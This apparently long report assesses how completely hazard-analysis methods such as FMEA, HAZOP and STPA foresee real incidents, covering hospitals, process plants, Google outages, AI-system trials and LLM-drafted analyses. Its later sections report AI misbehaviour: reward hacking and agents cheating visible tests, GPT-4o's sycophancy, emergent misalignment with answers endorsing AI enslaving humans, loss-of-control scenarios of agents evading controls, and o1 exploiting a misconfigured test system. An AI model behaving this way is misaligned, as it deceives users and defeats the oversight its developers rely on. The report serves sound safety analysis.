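Seven staff at a British clinic took about 30 hours of combined working time to analyse radiotherapy for lung cancer, and they listed 36 failure modes. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared the list with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years, during which the clinic treated 750 patients. The list covered 25 of the incidents, or 66%.

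One of the 13 missed incidents shows how much the result depends on how incidents are matched to the analysis. A software fault produced a treatment plan that the machine could not deliver. The team had listed "planner produces undeliverable plan", but gave human error and unrealistic requests from doctors as the causes. Gilmore and Rowbottom counted the incident as missed. Matching by outcome alone would count it as listed and raise coverage to 68%.

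*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) is the study in which the list of failure modes clearly predates the incidents. A hospital in Erlangen, Germany, started with 23 failure modes from an earlier FMEA and launched a new reporting system in September 2022. Over 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 described errors that had exposed or could have exposed a patient to unintended radiation. Ninety-one of these (68%) matched a listed failure mode. The department used the other 42 to write 16 new failure modes.

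The 68% depends heavily on one entry. Sixty-eight of the 91 matching reports were about healthy organs that somebody had left off the scan, mislabelled or outlined wrongly. Without that entry, the list covers only 23 of the remaining 65 reports, or 35%. The share is similar when counting types of failure instead of reports, as the original list included 11 of the 27 types that staff reported, or 41%.

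The reporting form may also have raised coverage. It showed the listed failures as buttons, which could have encouraged staff to report them more often than unlisted ones.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

| Study | What the researchers counted | Total | Of a listed type | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Incidents with two antibiotics | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Yang and colleagues | Near misses in planning | 33 | 20 | 61% |
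| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Incidents in lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Kornek and colleagues | All relevant reports | 133 | 91 | 68% |
| Kornek and colleagues | Near misses only | 31 | 17 | 55% |

The combined figure for the first four rows, 149 out of 226 reports (66%), mostly reflects one clinic's problem with outlining organs on scans. More than half of those reports come from Erlangen, and 30% of them concern that problem.

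The other samples are small. Even if the 22 antibiotic incidents were a random sample, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 77%. They are not random, because staff choose what to report. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. At the lung clinic, physicists and radiographers submitted all 38 reports and doctors submitted none. These studies therefore check the lists only against errors that some staff noticed and were willing to report.

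All four services were also already running when the teams analysed them. The teams knew the work well, which should have raised their coverage. People analysing a new system have less experience to draw on, so their coverage would probably be lower than the table shows.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether listing a failure helped to prevent it. In Erlangen, the problem with organ outlines was on the list from the start, and the experts had expected it several times a year. After ten months, reports showed that it happened at least once a month. The department responded with clearer procedures, better templates and training.

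### Ordinary failures that nobody wrote down

Most of the problems the teams missed were familiar ones. The 13 incidents missing from the lung clinic's list were six delays, three problems with appointment times, two occasions when staff did not take a required weekly image, one case in which nobody told a patient that the aim of treatment had changed, and the software fault. The manufacturer investigated the fault and considered it rare and unpredictable.

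Together, the antibiotic and lung studies describe 22 missed incidents, and the software fault is the only one that anybody called unpredictable. For the rest, both the kind of incident and its mechanism were foreseeable. Many of the specific incidents were probably foreseeable too, since ward staff know that patients sometimes don't get their medicine.

Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that their team mainly discussed what people might do wrong, and gave less thought to what they might not do at all. They suspect that scoring contributed to this. A delay or a missed conversation can distress a patient but often has no measurable physical effect, so its severity is hard to score. They suggest that teams consider, for every step, what ensures that it happens.

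Other methods already prompt analysts to consider actions that do not happen. HAZOP has the guide word NO, STPA has a question about commands that nobody gives, and the US military version of FMEA has a prompt for items that fail to start on time. Any of these would have given the antibiotic teams an obvious place to write "nurse does not give the dose", although none of the four studies tested whether the prompts work.

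The FMEA of the online shop's agent has the same gap, with no row for an agent that approves a refund and never sends it.

The new failure modes in Erlangen were mostly slips as well. Staff could type in the wrong figure for an earlier dose, choose the wrong scanning protocol, or forget to include the treatment couch in the plan. Another failure mode came from a deep-learning model that the clinic used for research to outline tumours automatically. The model could wrongly mark unhealthy but normal tissue as a tumour. In the clinic's example, it marked a tumour that doctors had already treated and brought under control, and the patient could receive radiation there again if nobody noticed. The clinic gave this failure a severity of 8 out of 10 and noted that somebody should double-check every tumour the model marks.

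This single case can't show how often hazard analyses miss AI errors, but here a model added a failure mode to a process whose staff had already done an FMEA.

### How serious the missed failures were

Missing four incidents in ten mattered less at the lung clinic because most of the missed incidents were trivial. The four failure modes that the team added afterwards had severity scores of 4 or less, and their highest risk priority number was 64. None of the 38 incidents harmed a patient.

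Two versions of the same stereotactic radiotherapy study ranked the 13 missed events differently. The conference abstract, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), placed them in the middle half of all the failure modes by risk priority number. The reporting system had rated three of them severe or critical. In the full paper a year later, Yang and colleagues placed the 13 in the lower half and found that they were significantly less severe than the failures the team had listed (p = 0.02). The later result deserves more weight, but the three high ratings still matter, because events that are less severe on average can include a few serious ones.

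In Erlangen, the 16 new failure modes had about the same risk priority numbers as the original 23 (p = 0.954). With groups this small, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Kornek and colleagues set aside reports with negligible effects before they wrote the new failure modes, whereas the lung clinic counted delays. This probably explains part of the difference between the two clinics.

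The highest-scoring new failure mode in Erlangen begins when a clerk mistypes a patient's date of birth, can't find the existing record and creates a second one. Staff may then plan the treatment without knowing that the patient has already had radiation. The department scored this 8 for severity and 320 overall. Staff reported it seven times, all near misses. The clinic had no standard way to detect duplicate records.

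The original list covered five of the six reported adverse events. Of the 31 near misses, it covered 14 that involved the organ outlines but only three of the other 17.

The results from the three clinics suggest that teams are more likely to miss minor failures than serious ones. But teams also miss some serious failures, and the duplicate record shows that these can be as mundane as a late appointment.

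### Accidents at process plants

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, used a less direct approach for process plants. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish plants, and 18 more from an accident database. They then judged which contributors to these incidents a team would have identified by applying four methods to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis, which looks for mistakes in operators' tasks, and the management oversight and risk tree, which looks for failures of management.

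Suokas and Pyy concluded that the methods would have found 55% of the contributors. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. The hardest contributors to find were maintenance errors, design errors and cases where operators misjudged the state of the process. They expected the methods to cover management problems mainly in general terms. An entry such as "poor maintenance planning" would give an engineer little idea of what to change.

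These analyses were hypothetical. Suokas and Pyy already knew what had contributed to each accident when they judged whether a team would have thought of it, so hindsight bias may have raised their figures.

They also counted contributors, while the hospital studies counted incidents. Suppose an accident has three contributors, and an analysis has a 55% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It will find at least one in about 91% of such accidents (1 − 0.45³), but all three in only about 17% (0.55³). An evaluator could therefore report either figure as the analysis's coverage. The higher one is reasonable if dealing with any one contributor would have prevented the accident.

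In a more recent study from the oil and gas industry, *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared HAZOPs of three facilities with lists of causes made later by another method, process flow failure modes. In this method, the leader follows the process through the drawings and writes down possible causes before the team meets. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes in total, and the later reviews listed 1,682. At the largest facility, which heats heavy oil to break it down into lighter products, 95 causes appeared only in the HAZOP and 1,024 only in the later review.

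HAZOP teams had often left out events that affect much of a plant at once, such as a fire or a loss of power. One team had considered no such events. A loss of compressed air can make many valves fail together, but according to MacGregor, teams tend to assume that they have covered such events by studying each pump and valve separately. The HAZOP teams did find some causes that the other method's leader could not have taken from the drawings, because only people who worked at the site knew about them.

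MacGregor, who has promoted the rival method since 2004, compared the HAZOPs with that method's lists rather than with actual accidents. The comparison shows that HAZOP teams leave out credible causes, but not how many of these would have led to harm. MacGregor estimates that one leader's HAZOPs in a year could leave about 32 potentially serious incidents unidentified. This figure depends on guesses that 10% of the missed causes could release a hazardous material and that 10% of those lack adequate safeguards.

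Accident investigations provide more direct evidence that omissions from hazard analyses contribute to accidents. MacGregor summarises Kaszniak's 2009 review of 21 major accidents between 1998 and 2008 that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated. The accidents killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common contributing failure was that the hazard analysis had not identified a credible cause.

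These investigations can't show what share of hazards an analysis finds. When a team finds a hazard and controls it, there is usually no accident to investigate, so the board's records contain the failures of hazard analysis but few of its successes.

### Start-up, shutdown and maintenance

Some practitioners blame the way companies use HAZOP. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of these studies, estimates that 70–80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation. Yet more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It claims that a HAZOP team will find nearly all major accident scenarios if it covers these activities and has a skilled leader, expert members and accurate drawings.

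The Finnish results partly support this, since maintenance errors were among the hardest contributors to find. The acetylene explosion in New Jersey is also consistent with it, because a study of the plant in normal production could easily have missed the open drain.

The claim is hard to test because it has so many conditions. When a HAZOP misses an accident, somebody can usually point to an outdated drawing or a missing expert. The claim also can't explain the omitted antibiotic doses, because giving patients their medicine is routine hospital work.

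The Process Improvement Institute has also had pairs of equally expert teams study the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The two workshops at the blood-clot clinic agreed far less. But the consultancy gives no details of how it matched the findings, and two teams with similar training may overlook the same hazard.

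### Google's outages

There is less evidence of this kind for STPA. Google began training its engineers in the method in 2021 and uses it to look for ways its software could fail. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, USENIX, 2024) describes a major outage from 2021. A program reduced a service's quota of computing resources whenever the service consistently used less. The program received wrong figures for an important service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could step in, but nothing alerted the engineers, and the cut caused the outage.

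STPA's steps lead to this problem fairly directly. "Reduces the quota below what the service needs" answers the second question, and wrong information is one of the four classes of loss scenario. However, the article does not say that anyone did the analysis before the outage. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the company has also used STPA to study several past outages. In such cases the engineers already know that something went wrong, which makes the cause easier to find.

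Falzone and Sloss also report that STPA has revealed hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems before they caused an outage. Each analysis took only weeks of engineers' time, and the company could then fix the problems. Their USENIX article does not give the number of outages those systems had afterwards, or the share of them that the analyses had listed. Once engineers have fixed a scenario, nobody can observe whether it would have happened.

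Google could measure coverage by keeping a dated list of scenarios for each system and comparing it with every later outage. It may have few such lists now, since most of the engineers who attended its STPA workshop did not later try the method on their own systems, according to Holthaus.

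## Trial hazard analyses of AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems that work in very different ways. The first is a Dutch early warning system that uses linear regression, a simple statistical formula, to estimate whether a premature baby is developing sepsis, and a doctor makes the final decision. The second, in Canada, learns from rewards how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, without anyone approving each dose. The third case covers tools that turn written descriptions into pictures. Some artists use these tools to make storyboards for videos.

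Rismani, who did the analyses, had more information about some systems than others. For the sepsis predictor, she relied on a meeting with its developers and a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two researchers monthly for eight months, and for the image tools, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. This work led to a step-by-step guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

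### Which steps of STPA carried over

The search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. Analysts can use STPA's four questions to find both an insulin pump releasing too little insulin and developers setting an image tool's safety filter so loosely that harmful pictures get through. However, whether an action was unsafe often depended more on the people and organisations around the system than on technical timing.

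The first step, where the team lists losses and draws the system boundary, changed the most. A storyboard tool is unlikely to cause deaths, so Rismani and colleagues listed losses of things such as creativity, diversity and reputation. The boundary was harder to draw because developers, who choose the data, the training method and the tests, told the researchers that they could see and control little of what a model had learned. PHASE therefore draws boundaries around the work of building and using a model instead of around the model itself. Each of the three systems had three boundaries, each with its own control diagram.

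Complex output made it hard to set the boundary of the analysis. An image tool can produce almost any picture, so "use of the tool" was too vague to show which hazards anyone could control. The researchers narrowed the boundary to making and publishing one storyboard, where people control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. The online shop could likewise analyse "answers to safety questions about heaters" instead of "conversations with customers", but it would then need a separate analysis for every other kind of conversation.

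The control diagrams also had to allow for changing roles. A sepsis alert that doctors are free to ignore only gives them information, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program in effect controls them.

PHASE deals with uncertain capability by adding a class of loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a model can do faster than anyone adapts the safeguards. These scenarios should prompt the shop's team to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model, since some emergent behaviour may appear. But they don't identify that behaviour, so the team still has to work out what to test for.

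Some of the hazards are just as broad. One entry for the sepsis predictor is a model or output that "does not meet performance requirements", which gives an engineer little idea of what to change. The loss scenarios are more useful. In one, a doctor misunderstands an alert and orders the wrong test. Checking only the model's accuracy could miss this danger, because the harm comes from both an imperfect alert and the doctor's misreading of it.

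### Looking inside the learned component

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often self-driving vehicles. All 31 treated the learned model as a single component, and all but two covered only the system's operation after release, leaving out how developers had collected the data and trained the model. This approach may be enough for an ordinary brake computer, but a learned model may act dangerously because of its training data, its reward or the design of its network.

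Qi and colleagues' extension of STPA, DeepSTPA, adds the development process to the control diagram and divides the model into its layers. They tried it on an emergency braking system that learns from rewards. Among the unsafe control actions they found was a developer designing an incomplete reward, such as one that omits a secondary goal. Checking for incomplete rewards would also lead the shop's team to the reward for closed tickets, even if the team had left the managers out of its diagram.

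The results from inside the network are less convincing. They include entries such as that a layer may extract too little information from its input, or that the network may wrongly predict which action will earn the most reward. These entries describe types of error but not the traffic conditions in which the car would make them. The proposed remedies, such as more varied training data, are general good practice that a competent developer might well follow anyway.

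Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA, their own method, with another group's STPA of an emergency braking system. They rated DeepSTPA as identifying hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA "partially", but their comparison table contains no hazard counts. They also rated DeepSTPA as slower, costlier and more difficult.

Whether the model's internals are worth analyzing depends on how much of them the analysts can interpret. They can check the size of a layer, but drawing an arrow between two layers wouldn't explain why the shop's agent goes along with a customer's false belief. PHASE's boundary around development and use seems more practical for such a model, though it leaves the mechanism unexplained.

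### An AI developer that uses its own agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a company instead of a product. The company is a generic AI developer whose staff use AI agents to write code. They studied the danger that people could no longer check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They worked from public documents and did not claim to describe any particular company.

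Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use HAZOP because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intention and does not allow for a system that works against its controls. They chose not to use FMEA because it lists the failures of individual parts and is less suited to harm from interactions. Both reasons fit the known limits of the methods, but they didn't try either method, so their study can't show what either would have missed. They also decided not to estimate probabilities, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has happened yet.

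Carlucci and colleagues used three other methods. The first results came from Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks a written plan for missing controllers and feedback. The researchers applied it to published safety policies and laws and found about 50 places where these were incomplete or inconsistent. Nobody was named as responsible for some duties, including assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. The documents also named somebody who could expand a model's use but nobody who could restrict it. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have assigned these duties internally, so the finding applies only to the published policies.

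The STPA drew attention to slow feedback, which can lead to harm even when no part fails. In one unsafe control action, the safety staff stop an agent only after it has done harm, because the warning reached them late or the decision took too long. This finding is useful, but applying HAZOP's guide word LATE to "stop the agent" could probably have produced it too.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for harm that arises when ordinary variations in several activities combine. A FRAM analysis by Carlucci and colleagues suggested that a company might loosen several safeguards a little at a time, each for a sensible reason. If the reasons are the same, such as pressure to work faster, the safeguards weaken together and no longer back each other up. A new model can also arrive overnight, while the safeguards still suit the old one. This second scenario is close to PHASE's scenario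 of changing capabilities, but Carlucci and colleagues cite that earlier study, so they may not have reached it independently.

HAZOP was rejected partly because it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. FRAM doesn't cover one either, because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. FRAM also works best when analysts watch people do their jobs, and these analysts had only documents. They discarded two of their draft patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

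Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly arrive at "different control structures and different hazard sets". They regard this as normal for such methods and ask readers to treat the results as one defensible application. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues measured weak to moderate reliability for STPA, which supports this warning. A second team might well have missed the slow feedback or found a more serious problem.

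### A list of prompts for loss of control

Teams that lack experience with AI models could instead use a list of ways an AI system could cause trouble. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides such a list for each part of a control loop. The entries are meant to serve as extra guide words when analysts look for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.

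In one entry, the AI has different goals from those its designer intended, and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. Other entries cover an AI that processes information faster than its human controller and an AI so valuable that people come to depend on it. The shop's team might use the entry about goals to consider whether its agent is trying to close tickets rather than solve problems.

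The list covers only a simple arrangement in which people supervise a process that contains an AI. It excludes management layers, so it would not lead the shop to the managers who set the reward. It also excludes groups of agents and systems that modify their own training. Barrett and colleagues compiled it largely from existing concerns about AI, so it has no entry for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

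They tried the list on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages, but did not compare it with other methods. They say that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards. They also consider the possibility that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI. In that case, there would be no effective control structure to draw, but they suggest that trying to draw one could at least show designers that they should not build the system.

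### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

Several of these teams used a language model. Carlucci and colleagues used one to propose loss scenarios, and warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider. The main attraction is the low cost. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, and identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of stakeholders. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

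People then had to supervise the merging of those 1,159 hazards into 50. Some of the 50 are closer to missing features than to hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard. Others are more serious, such as the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Hong and colleagues say they wouldn't have thought of this without such a systematic analysis, and they use examples like it to argue that developers could have anticipated many "unintended consequences". But the three hazards for which they went on to design controls were less dangerous: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent.

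*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects results from earlier trials. In one, 64% of a model's hazard analysis responses contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. When researchers tested four leading models on HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. "Useful" is a lower standard than "valid", so these figures don't show that one method is easier to automate than another. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without human help and found weaknesses in both models' work.

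Models do better on narrower tasks. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model identify which hazards could lead to which losses in five examples from the *STPA Handbook*. On four of them, it scored between 88% and 100% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false links. On the fifth, a radiation therapy system, it found every link in the handbook but scored only 66.7% because half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook. The handbook is public, so the answers may have been in the model's training data.

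AI models have improved quickly, and newer ones may make fewer errors than those in these trials. But a lower error rate wouldn't show how many hazards a model left out, because most of these figures measure only whether the hazards it wrote down were sensible.

### A drafting tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool designed to prevent one kind of omission. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and STPA question, and the language model must either fill in an unsafe control action or explain why the question doesn't apply. The model can't skip an entry, but it can still leave out a controller, because it also proposes the controllers.

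*Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports hazard analyses by five models of a car's emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Since no safety engineers analysed the same systems or scored the results, nobody knows how many of the extra entries were useful. A team that relied on a single model could not tell from its output whether another model would have listed far more or far fewer.

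The researchers also ran the tool on a description of itself, to see whether it would rediscover eight rules they had derived for such tools using STPA. One rule, for example, was to log every call to the model. A pair of strong models recovered all eight rules, while a weaker pair recovered three. The researchers used a keyword search to judge whether a rule had been recovered, and longer descriptions tended to produce more matches, so the exact scores are less reliable than the difference between the pairs. In an earlier run, giving a model more rules appeared to help it find more hazards in the tool, but the researchers reported that this result disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings.

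The clearest gain came from a separate set of 21 rules for writing an analysis, such as covering all four STPA questions and not inventing safety standards. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers and scored each response from 0 to 2. The rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. This is good evidence that specific rules make a draft more careful, but the test didn't measure whether the draft included more real hazards.

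### How a draft can narrow the search

Siddique argues that an AI draft can make human analysts worse at finding hazards the AI missed. Analysts spend their time checking the AI's entries, and may doubt a hazard that it didn't list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis. Siddique calls the result a "competence shadow".

Using an AI could reduce the number of hazards found if people read its draft before doing their own analysis. Suppose people working alone find 60% of the hazards, an AI finds 50%, and each misses hazards independently of the other. Together they find 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%. If reading the AI's draft first reduces the people's own share to 30%, the total falls to 65%. If their share falls below 20%, the total is lower than the 60% they would have found without the AI. In practice, people and the AI probably miss some of the same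 hazards, which would reduce the benefit further.

The evidence for such a large effect comes mostly from other fields. In an experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task that was beyond the AI's abilities. Siddique's figure that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft is an estimate. Still, one of the proposed remedies, having people write their own list before they see the AI's, would take little effort. In the heater case, a draft that listed missing instructions as the cause would give a reviewer a plausible explanation and little reason to look for another.

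### New hazards or familiar ones

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes hazard scenarios in the style of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The user picks an outcome, such as an emergency landing, and a small language model lists contributing factors and writes an account of what happened. A model that learns from accident reports might only repeat them. The researchers call a scenario "novel" if it combines contributing factors in a new way, even if it involves no previously unknown way for something to fail.

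The tool's plausibility score also favours familiar factors. For a scenario with *p* factors, let *d*ₖ be the number of groups of *k* factors that have occurred together with the chosen outcome in past reports, and C(*p*, *k*) the number of such groups that are possible. The score is

plausibility = *d*₁ / C(*p*, 1) + *d*₂ / C(*p*, 2) + … + *d*ₚ / C(*p*, *p*)

For example, an emergency landing might involve ice, darkness and a misunderstanding on the radio. If each factor and two of the three pairs have occurred with emergency landings before, but never all three factors together, the score is 3/3 + 2/3 + 0/1, or about 1.67 out of a possible 3. If the third factor were instead a cause that nobody has ever reported, the score would be at most 2/3 + 1/3 + 0/1, or 1. An unreported factor therefore always lowers a scenario's score, though a new combination of known factors can still score well.

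Mascia and colleagues judged realism by comparing each scenario with the most similar of 1,993 real reports they had set aside. They point out that a scenario can be realistic without resembling any of these reports, but their measure can't detect that. They chose the reports at random rather than by date, so the test doesn't show whether the tool could have anticipated later incidents.

Further training on past reports did not reliably help. The best of the three models failed to produce a valid scenario of the requested type 4% of the time before training on 1,000 reports and 97% of the time afterwards. When the prompt included three example reports, the failure rate was about the same, at 12% with training and 13% without. These were small models, so the result is weak evidence of how larger ones would respond.

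New combinations are still worth finding. At the acetylene plant in New Jersey, the danger came from the combination of a leaking valve, an open drain and a hot heater, each of which was ordinary. Language models can also supply knowledge that a team lacks. The danger of sending hikers out in bad conditions was new to Hong and colleagues, but a park ranger would probably already know about it. In Aven's terms, such hazards are known to somebody but not to the analysts, and a model trained on a wide range of text should help most with these. None of these trials shows a model finding a hazard that was unknown to everyone.

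### Whether anyone checked the lists against later incidents

None of the studies compared its hazards with incidents that happened afterwards.

| Study | What the researchers analysed | What they compared the results with |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Sepsis predictor, insulin system, image tools | Research literature and experts' opinions |
| Qi and colleagues | Emergency brakes | Another group's STPA, using their own ratings |
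| Carlucci and colleagues | Generic AI developer | Public evidence, for the STECA results |
| Hong and colleagues | Trail chatbot | Their own judgement |
| *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | Three physical systems and two AI tools | Keyword searches and a second model's verdicts |
| Mascia and colleagues | Aviation incidents | Past reports chosen at random |

The trials therefore show that people can carry out STPA on AI systems and get results they find useful. They give no coverage figure comparable to the hospital studies' 59% to 68%, because the sepsis predictor and the insulin system were still in development and a generic company has no incident records.

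The image tools would be the easiest to check, because the public was already using them when Rismani and colleagues did their analysis. A reviewer could count how many later incidents the published list covers. They would have to match incidents to loss scenarios rather than to hazards, since a hazard as broad as "the dissemination of false or harmful content" would cover almost any complaint about a picture. They would also need to report how many scenarios never happened. Otherwise a list like the trail chatbot's, with more than a thousand hazards, could score well just because it is long.

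## Whether emergent model behaviours were predicted

The trial analyses of AI systems had no later incidents to check them against. Published research can provide a partial check, because AI researchers have warned about particular kinds of model behaviour in dated papers for more than a decade. Five behaviours have a clear enough history to compare the earliest warning with the first observation. A warning can be right about the kind of behaviour, its mechanism, the system that shows it and when it appears, but few are right about all four.

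### Reward hacking

A system hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so could earn it by closing its eyes. If the robot instead earned a reward for each mess it cleaned up, it could make more messes to clean.

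"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) traced reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designers intended, to six general causes. One is that a system often can't observe whether it has met the real goal, so designers reward what it can see. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a designer might notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

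Reward hacking had been observed before this warning. Amodei and colleagues cite an experiment in which an evolutionary program was supposed to design a circuit that kept time but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Game-playing programs had also exploited glitches to win. Their new contribution was the forecast that reward hacking was a general problem and would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

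That forecast has held up well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming exercises and told them that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before the agents could see any teammates' work, 33% cheated to pass. The 2016 paper was right about the kind of behaviour and the mechanism, but its example was a robot rather than a language model writing code, and it gave no dates.

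In 2016, a HAZOP team could have applied the guide word OTHER THAN to the intention "reward the robot for a clean office" and written "rewards an office that looks clean". STPA would have identified the same problem through the developers' choice of reward. An FMEA would probably have listed a covered camera, but as a breakdown, and the team would have scored its occurrence low because cameras rarely get covered by chance. Training makes the robot much more likely to cover its camera, because it reinforces whatever raises the reward. As with the shop's closed tickets, all of this assumes that the team treats the reward as part of the system.

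### GPT-4o in April 2025

Researchers call a model's excessive agreeableness sycophancy. The 2016 paper described the mechanism in outline, giving "does the user seem happy when they see the office?" as an example of an easily obtained signal that doesn't quite track what the designer wants. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, later observed that language models tended to repeat users' stated views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

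On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

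OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

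OpenAI's tests before release gave good results, but none of them checked for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems at the time. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the training, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in both. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results and released the update.

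The failure therefore came after hazard identification. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A HAZOP team could have found the hazard by applying the guide word NO to that instruction. But nobody turned this hazard into a test that could stop a launch. Of the three methods, STPA would have been the most useful here, because it treats the decision to release a model as a command and examines the feedback that informs it. An FMEA that considered one change at a time could have approved every change.

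The online shop's heater case is a small version of this. A customer who is told that the heater is safe under a blanket may well give the agent a thumbs-up.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant that answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

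Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising. This is unusually good evidence about foreseeability, because hindsight bias could not affect people who didn't know which results were real. If anything, the survey overstates how foreseeable the behaviour was, since judging a result on a list is easier than thinking of it.

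Earlier papers had warned that a model might behave badly in situations unlike its training. That general warning covers this kind of harm only loosely, and an engineer could not have worked out from it that training a model on insecure code would change its answers to questions about humanity.

A HAZOP of the training would not have done much better. Applying the guide word AS WELL AS to "the model learns to write this code" gives "the model learns something else as well", which is too broad to act on. STPA would have marked training on insecure code as unsafe, but only because the model would then write insecure code. However, a team that used PHASE, the guideline by Rismani and colleagues, might have repeated its general safety tests even after such narrow training, and so found the behaviour without predicting it.

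Researchers have since made the behaviour partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity inside models as they read the test questions, before any narrow training, and used it to predict in some detail how well aligned the answers would be after that training. This may help a developer who already knows about emergent misalignment decide where to look for it, but nobody had a reason to make the measurement in 2024.

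### Agents that left their test environments

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) discussed how to confine an AI far more intelligent than people that might talk or trick its way out. The first clear case of an AI getting around its confinement was much more ordinary. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model, faced with a broken security exercise, had used a misconfigured part of the test system to get the answer.

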